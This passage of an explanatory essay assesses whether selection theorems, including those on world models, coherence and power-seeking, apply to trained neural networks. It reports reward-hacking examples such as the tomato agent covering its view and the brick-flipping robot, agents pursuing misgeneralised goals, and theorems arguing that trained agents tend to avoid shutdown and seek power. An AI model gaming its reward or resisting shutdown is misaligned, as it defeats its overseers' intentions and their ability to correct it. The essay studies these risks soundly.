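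The trained network's image looked identical to the bred network's, but the two networks' internals were very different. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and changing certain individual weights adjusted one feature, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output was symmetric, and changing any weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They also described the neurons' activity along other axes, but found no tidier structure.

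The two skull networks show that behaviour alone doesn't determine internal organisation, at least in networks this small. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the difference, because gradient descent wasn't the only difference in how they were made. Picbreeder's networks grew from small ones, and its visitors had no fixed target. Visitors also chose among mutated copies in every generation, so a network whose mutations changed the image in orderly ways had an advantage. Training on one finished picture doesn't favour such networks. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent in general either, and they expect similar disorder from evolution towards a single fixed objective.

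Their evidence about language models is anecdotal. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. It might have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, or one mechanism that received a poorer signal for the animals.

Training can assign jobs to parts that designers have already separated. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks whose layers split into branches and later rejoin, and the branches specialise without a rule requiring it. Similarly, training gave five of Gemma's attention heads a shared job, but the heads were already separate by design, as they are in every transformer.

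The clearest small parts come from networks forced to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do the task. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

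One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The models generally still did a task well when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit for that task at average values, and did badly when they froze the circuit instead, which supports a mechanism conclusion.

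The quotation circuit still isn't an isolated module, because 32 of its main components' 41 connections serve something else. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits, so a network with readable connections can still use the same ones for several jobs.

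### The pressures in ordinary training

Language-model training contains varied tasks with shared subproblems, since a single batch of text may include recipes, proofs and arguments that all rely on the same grammar. This resembles the fast-switching limit of Kashtan and colleagues' model, in which the system learns all its goals at once. But their model becomes modular only when a modular solution is the only good one, and a large network can fit the same text in many ways.

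Most training also includes weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights and may have the opposite effect to a penalty on connections. In the example with two weights, the squared penalty is 1/2 if the weight is split equally and 1 if it is all on one connection, so weight decay favours splitting it. A penalty for each connection would favour using one. Standard training usually has no activity penalty, and weight decay doesn't replace the one in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem, because their condition for modularity is the same however large the weight penalty is.

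Ordinary training also doesn't penalize connections. In an ordinary layer, the computer multiplies by every weight, even those that are zero, and a connection between distant neurons takes no more computation than one between neighbours. Engineers can add a penalty, as in the navigation experiments, or impose sparsity directly. Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Developers who compete on capability and cost therefore have a reason not to penalize connections or impose sparsity.

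## Whether the premises hold for machine-learning training

Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections, so a theorem that derives modules from such a penalty doesn't apply. Between them, the theorems about preferences, world models and memory assume that a network performs nearly as well as possible, that it does so on particular goals, that training can find a better strategy where one exists, that training rewards the quantity in the theorem, and that the environment is finite and its rules don't change.

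### Low loss and low regret

Developers usually track a network's average loss during training. For a network that predicts events, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For the sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, a network that always gives the correct 70% has an average loss of 0.611, and one that always gives 72% has an average loss of 0.612. Few developers would notice the difference, yet the error of two percentage points is enough to give an agent a regret of nearly 0.99 on a bet about a long run of openings.

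The loss also doesn't show how much better the network could have done. The best possible predictor of a door that opens at random 69.9% of the time has the same loss of 0.612. Regret is measured against the best achievable performance, which nobody knows for most real tasks. Developers often compare agents with people instead, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, point out that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.

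Nayebi's theorems require low regret only on average, which is closer to what training produces. When the agent can see the true state, the average is taken over bets, one for each combination of a state, an action, a next state and a number of successes. If an agent has an average regret of 3% on bets about 10,000 attempts, an observer can recover the transition probabilities with an average error of at most about 0.06. But an environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has about 20 million such bets, all weighted equally, whereas developers choose the proportions of tasks in training. If the bets made up a thousandth of the training tasks, an agent could fail completely on every bet and still have an overall regret of 0.1%.

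Another reply is that training keeps improving, so theorems about perfect agents describe where it is heading. In a review under Wentworth's post, DragonGod argued that it is much easier to prove what optimisation produces in the limit than at any earlier stage, and that properties selected in the limit should become more robust with scale. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, conjecture that under mild conditions a tendency that holds in the limit will also hold after some finite amount of training. The conjecture gives no estimate of that amount, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular network has reached it.

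### Goals that training leaves out

A network can do well on everything in training and still do badly on the theorem's goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its training was consistent with at least two goals, getting the coin and finishing the level. Its success in training therefore put no limit on its regret on the goal of getting coins placed elsewhere.

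*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a similar agent that learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He argues that a language model is unlikely to hoard keys if it can explain why doing so is a mistake.

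This is the best reason to expect trained systems to be competent at goals that were not part of their training. But Thorstad's evidence about language models comes from asking GPT-4o what it would do, and the experiments with writing competitions suggest that such answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave.

Richens and colleagues describe conditions that would satisfy the premise more directly. If agents have to succeed at unfamiliar tasks on their first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill them, the survivors will have low regret on tasks they have never practised. Developers apply a mild version of this selection when they test several trained models on new tasks and release the best one. But they can't test models on every goal in the proofs, because some goals require runs of luck that almost never happen.

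### Strategies that training never reaches

The coherence argument assumes that selection removes a strategy whenever a better one exists. Gradient descent makes small changes to one network, so it can miss a better strategy if the steps towards it don't reduce the loss.

Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or enter a room. Inside the room, pressing a button brings 10 and doing anything else brings nothing. The agent enters with probability $p$ and, once inside, presses the button with probability $q$. Its expected reward is

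$$1 - p + 10pq$$

The slope of this expression is $10q-1$ with respect to $p$ and $10p$ with respect to $q$. If $p$ starts at 0.02 and $q$ at 0.05, entering usually brings nothing, so training makes the agent enter less often. Because it seldom enters, it learns about the button slowly, and $p$ falls to zero before $q$ reaches 0.06. From then on the agent always takes the safe reward, although it could earn 10. If training adjusts the two probabilities directly in very small steps, it finds the better plan only if $p+q$ starts above 0.1.

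Selection among variants does not have this problem. Suppose agents with fixed values of $p$ and $q$ leave copies in proportion to their rewards. An agent that always enters and always presses leaves ten times as many copies as one that always plays safe. Even if it starts as one in a million, its descendants match the cautious agents in number after six rounds. But that variant has to arise first. Random changes to a network with billions of parameters will almost never create a complicated new strategy, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all the parameters at once.

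In a footnote to the same review, DragonGod suggested that any two optimisation processes with the same objective, the same set of possible designs and the same "optimisation power" are identical for the purposes of selection theorems. The button example shows that this is hard to apply, because someone would first have to measure each process's power on the specific problem. Newcomb's problem is a harder case, because copying agents according to their rewards leads to the opposite choice from value-based learning.

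Turner and Tadepalli give a real example of a strategy that a training algorithm can't find. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room. Rewards in the other rooms therefore can't influence what the agent learns, however large they are. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that records how to return to places it has found, solved the game.

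Better exploration is therefore one remedy. Another is to start with a network already trained on human writing. Such a network will sometimes try the strategies that people describe, which is like starting with higher values of $p$ and $q$. This helps less with strategies that nobody has written about. An agent can keep a dominated strategy indefinitely if it never tries the one that dominates it during training.

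### Which solution training favours

When many networks fit the training data, a selection theorem about trained systems has to establish which of them training tends to find. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches this by measuring the volume of parameter settings around each solution that fit the data almost as well.

Suppose a solution has one parameter, $w$, whose best value is zero. If the loss near that value is $w^2$, keeping it below 0.0001 requires $w$ to stay within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is $w^4$, $w$ can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. If the limit is lowered to 0.00000001, the flatter solution's range is a hundred times as wide as the other's. The width of the range is proportional to the permitted loss raised to the power $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the theory's learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for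 the first solution and 1/4 for the second.

A Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter values and updates on the data, favours solutions with a low score on

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss per example. Let one solution be perfect, with $L=0$ and $\lambda=50$, and let another have a loss of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 20. After 1,000 examples the imperfect solution scores about 148 and the perfect one about 345, so the learner strongly favours the imperfect one. The perfect solution takes the lead only after about 31,000 examples. A learner can therefore settle for a while on a solution that a theorem about optimal agents excludes, even if a better one is available.

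Work on simplicity bias reaches a related conclusion by counting the parameter settings that produce each function. In a network with 30 two-position switches, one function might require all 30 to be in a certain position, while a simpler one depends on only ten, so the other 20 can be in any position. About a million settings then produce the simpler function, and only one produces the other. If both functions fit the data and training picks one of these settings at random, the result will almost certainly be the simpler function. Real networks can also compute simple functions in far more ways than complicated ones.

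Neither idea implies that the favoured solution contains a planner, because a rule of thumb that works in training may be even simpler. The formula describes a Bayesian learner, while gradient descent follows a single path that depends on its starting point and step size. Nobody has shown in general that the two favour the same solutions. In his comment on Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa said that research on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others, didn't yet seem to have good applications.

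### Reward and the learned goal

Training may also reward something other than the quantity in the theorem. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another case, developers wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. The robot turned the red brick on its end instead.

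Examples like these date from 2017 to 2020 and involve simple systems. Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes, but understanding what someone wants doesn't guarantee doing it. The March 2026 LessWrong post that compared language models to lookup tables assumed that current models cheat on tasks.

A theorem about competence can still apply to an agent that games its reward, if competence is measured by the reward as written rather than the one its designers intended. The tomato agent was good at reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it had to know, in the sense of an information conclusion, what a bucket does to its view. Anyone who assumed it was competent at gardening would have wrongly concluded that it had to know what water does to tomatoes.

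A gap can also open between the reward and what the network learns to pursue. In a basic policy-gradient method, the change in a network's parameters $w$ after each action is proportional to

$$R\,\nabla_w \ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. The gradient, $\nabla_w$, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that action more likely. The reward determines how far they move. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or to want it.

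Alex Turner drew attention to this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise it, reward changes a network and so affects how it generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward in situations unlike those in training. The CoinRun agent is an example. Each reward for reaching a coin strengthened the behaviour that had taken the agent there, which was running to the end of the level.

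Turner's argument most weakens theorems that attribute a goal to the agent. Even if maximising a certain reward provably requires some behaviour, a network trained on that reward may not show the behaviour in new situations. The argument weakens the theorems about world models and memory less, because they depend on how well the agent performs, regardless of why.

### Environments that change

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can always return to any state. Nayebi makes much the same assumptions for the case where the agent can see the true state.

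Real environments wear out, get updates and respond to the agent. Suppose the sticky door wears down and its chance of opening falls steadily from 90% to 50% over a hundred pushes. The average is 70%, so a competent robot would switch its bets at almost the same count as for a door that always opens 70% of the time. An observer who assumed a fixed probability would infer 70%, which is wrong for nearly every push.

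If the state includes the door's wear, with ten levels that each have a fixed chance of opening, the rules no longer change. But a worn door never becomes new again, so the robot can't get from every state to every other, which violates another assumption. Adding detail also multiplies the number of states. An environment with 50 features that can each be on or off is finite, but it has about a quadrillion states, far too many for anyone to question an agent about each one.

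Nayebi's results for hidden states suit this case better, because the wear can be part of the hidden state and he doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other. His lottery method needs no further assumption about how the environment develops, and he suggests that observers could use it on advanced systems in open-ended settings. He expects the stronger assumptions behind his recovery of general rules to hold in restricted settings with a limited set of tasks that people can reset. So an observer in a changing environment may be able to learn what an agent predicts about the next push without getting a model that will still be valid next year.

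### Theorems that assume only competence

The best reply to most of these objections is that a theorem about competent agents doesn't depend on how they were trained. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, for example, covers any system that does well enough at the bets, whether it came from gradient descent, evolution or a programmer, so local steps, simplicity bias and the difference between reward and goal don't matter.

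Nayebi's premise is weaker than the original and easier to test, because it limits average regret rather than worst-case regret. Someone who tries an agent on 1,000 randomly chosen bets can estimate its average success rate to within about three percentage points. If they can also work out the best achievable rate on those bets, they can estimate its average regret. No sample can establish a limit on the worst case, because the agent might fail completely on a bet that nobody tried.

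The reply limits what the theorem can show. A theorem that assumes a system is competent can't predict when training will produce one, just as a driving test can't predict who will pass or how many lessons they will need. It can describe what a competent system must know about its environment, but not what the system will try to do when nobody sets it a goal.

That matters for the uses Wentworth had in mind. A developer can find out what information a finished system contains without a theory of training. But predicting whether a training run will produce an inner agent with goals of its own requires such a theory, because the answer depends on which of the many possible networks training will find.

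### How the power-seeking theorems changed their premises

One line of research has changed its premises several times to try to make its results apply to trained systems. It began with an old argument that agents with very different goals will all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The standard example is an agent that wants to avoid being shut down because it can achieve little once it is off.

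In the version for optimal policies that they presented at a conference in 2021, Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect future reward from there:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the current state, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy collects from that state onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many possible reward functions. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state and collects whatever reward that state has. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

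The theorem about behaviour depends on rearranging rewards. In Turner and Tadepalli's simplified example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost, or he can escape and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. The ghost is the best ending in two and a fruit is the best in the other four, so most arrangements favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, the same happens wherever the options after one choice include a copy of the options after the other. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

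The claim that optimal policies tend to seek power is not true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often. They acknowledged that the theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully see, and that developers don't choose reward functions by rearranging rewards at random.

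Turner and Tadepalli removed the premise of optimality in 2022, requiring only that the process for choosing behaviour be "retargetable". Suppose some settings of the process, such as its reward function, lead it to choose outcome A over B. If each of these settings can be rearranged in $n$ different ways that make the process choose B, and no two of them produce the same rearranged setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because when a setting leads him to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit makes him escape.

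This covers some imperfect learners. In Montezuma's Revenge, an algorithm might be able to explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the reward depends on the items the agent holds at the end, the agent stays in the first room only when the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two values then makes it leave. No reward can make DQN leave the first room, so DQN isn't retargetable in this way.

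Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value methods that can teach a system many different tasks. They speculate that different rewards would also give an advanced agent different internal goals. Turner has since said that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about alignment, and he considers the 2022 paper more likely to apply to realistic training.

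However, counting all possible rewards doesn't account for what a particular training run does. Victoria Krakovna, who had praised selection theorems for applying directly to machine learning, tried to account for this in 2023 work with János Kramár. They consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, and assume that the agent learns one at random. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and one of its options is to shut down.

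Since the agent never saw the new states, rearranging their rewards leaves its behaviour in training unchanged. If a goal favours shutdown, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state that the agent can visit again and again. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but collects the other repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to stay on. If there are $n$ such states, at least

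$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90%.

The swap requires the agent to give enough weight to future rewards. If the agent needs five steps to reach a state where it can remain, the discount factor must be above about 0.72. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. Without that assumption, the conclusion can reverse. If every state had a reward of −1, an agent would lose 1 by shutting down and more by staying on, so it would shut down.

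The assumption of a random draw is the hardest to defend. Randomly rearranging the rewards of unseen states would usually give the agent a patchwork of unrelated preferences, yet the CoinRun agent carried over one simple pattern and ran to the end of the level. That looks more like simplicity bias than an even draw from all the goals that fit. Such a bias could make shutdown avoidance more or less common, depending on which goals are simple for the network. The theorem can't determine which, because it weights every arrangement equally.

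A later paper, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), examines what the theorems would show even if their premises held. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time and allows any ranking of final outcomes. He keeps the assumption that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation forces them to. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a generally useful goal, but that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

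For example, an agent might have two options. The first guarantees a choice between two outcomes. The second is a coin toss that gives either a choice among ten outcomes or a single fixed one. If the agent finds each outcome acceptable with a probability of 10%, the first option gives it an acceptable outcome 19% of the time and the second 38% of the time. If the probability is 90%, the figures are 99% and 95%, so the first option is better. Tarsney finds that power predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control.

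Thorstad raises a more basic objection, that we learn little about an agent from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. An agent that values being off more than anything else will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of its values favour staying on. The number of such rearrangements matters only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and the 2021 theorem gives no reason to think so. He also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, the outcome people fear.

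His most telling example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do. A defender would have to explain which differences between states a trained agent is likely to care about, which again requires a theory of what training favours.

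*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions like Krakovna and Kramar's, and small gridworlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Premises and evidence

| Premise | Theorems that need it | Evidence from training |
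|---|---|---|
| Performance close to the best possible | Good regulator theorems (exact optimality); Richens and colleagues (every goal); Nayebi (on average) | Learned policies are rarely optimal. The agents Richens and colleagues tested failed completely at some goals, but observers could still recover their models. |
| Competence at the theorem's goals | Theorems on world models and memory | The CoinRun and key-collecting agents did well in training and pursued the wrong goal elsewhere. Broader training may reduce such errors. |
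| Training can reach the better strategy | Coherence theorems, when someone uses them to predict what training produces; Turner and Tadepalli, through retargetability | DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore solved the game. |
| Training rewards the quantity in the theorem, and the agent learns to pursue it | Coherence theorems, when someone uses them to predict an agent's goals; Turner and colleagues | The tomato and brick-stacking agents exploited their rewards. The CoinRun agent learned a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. |
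| A finite environment with fixed rules | Richens and colleagues; Nayebi, when states are visible; Turner and colleagues; Krakovna and Kramar | Real environments change. Treating the changes as part of a hidden state helps, but makes general rules harder to recover. |
| An even draw from all goals that fit the training data | Krakovna and Kramar | The CoinRun agent carried over a simple pattern, which suggests an uneven draw. |
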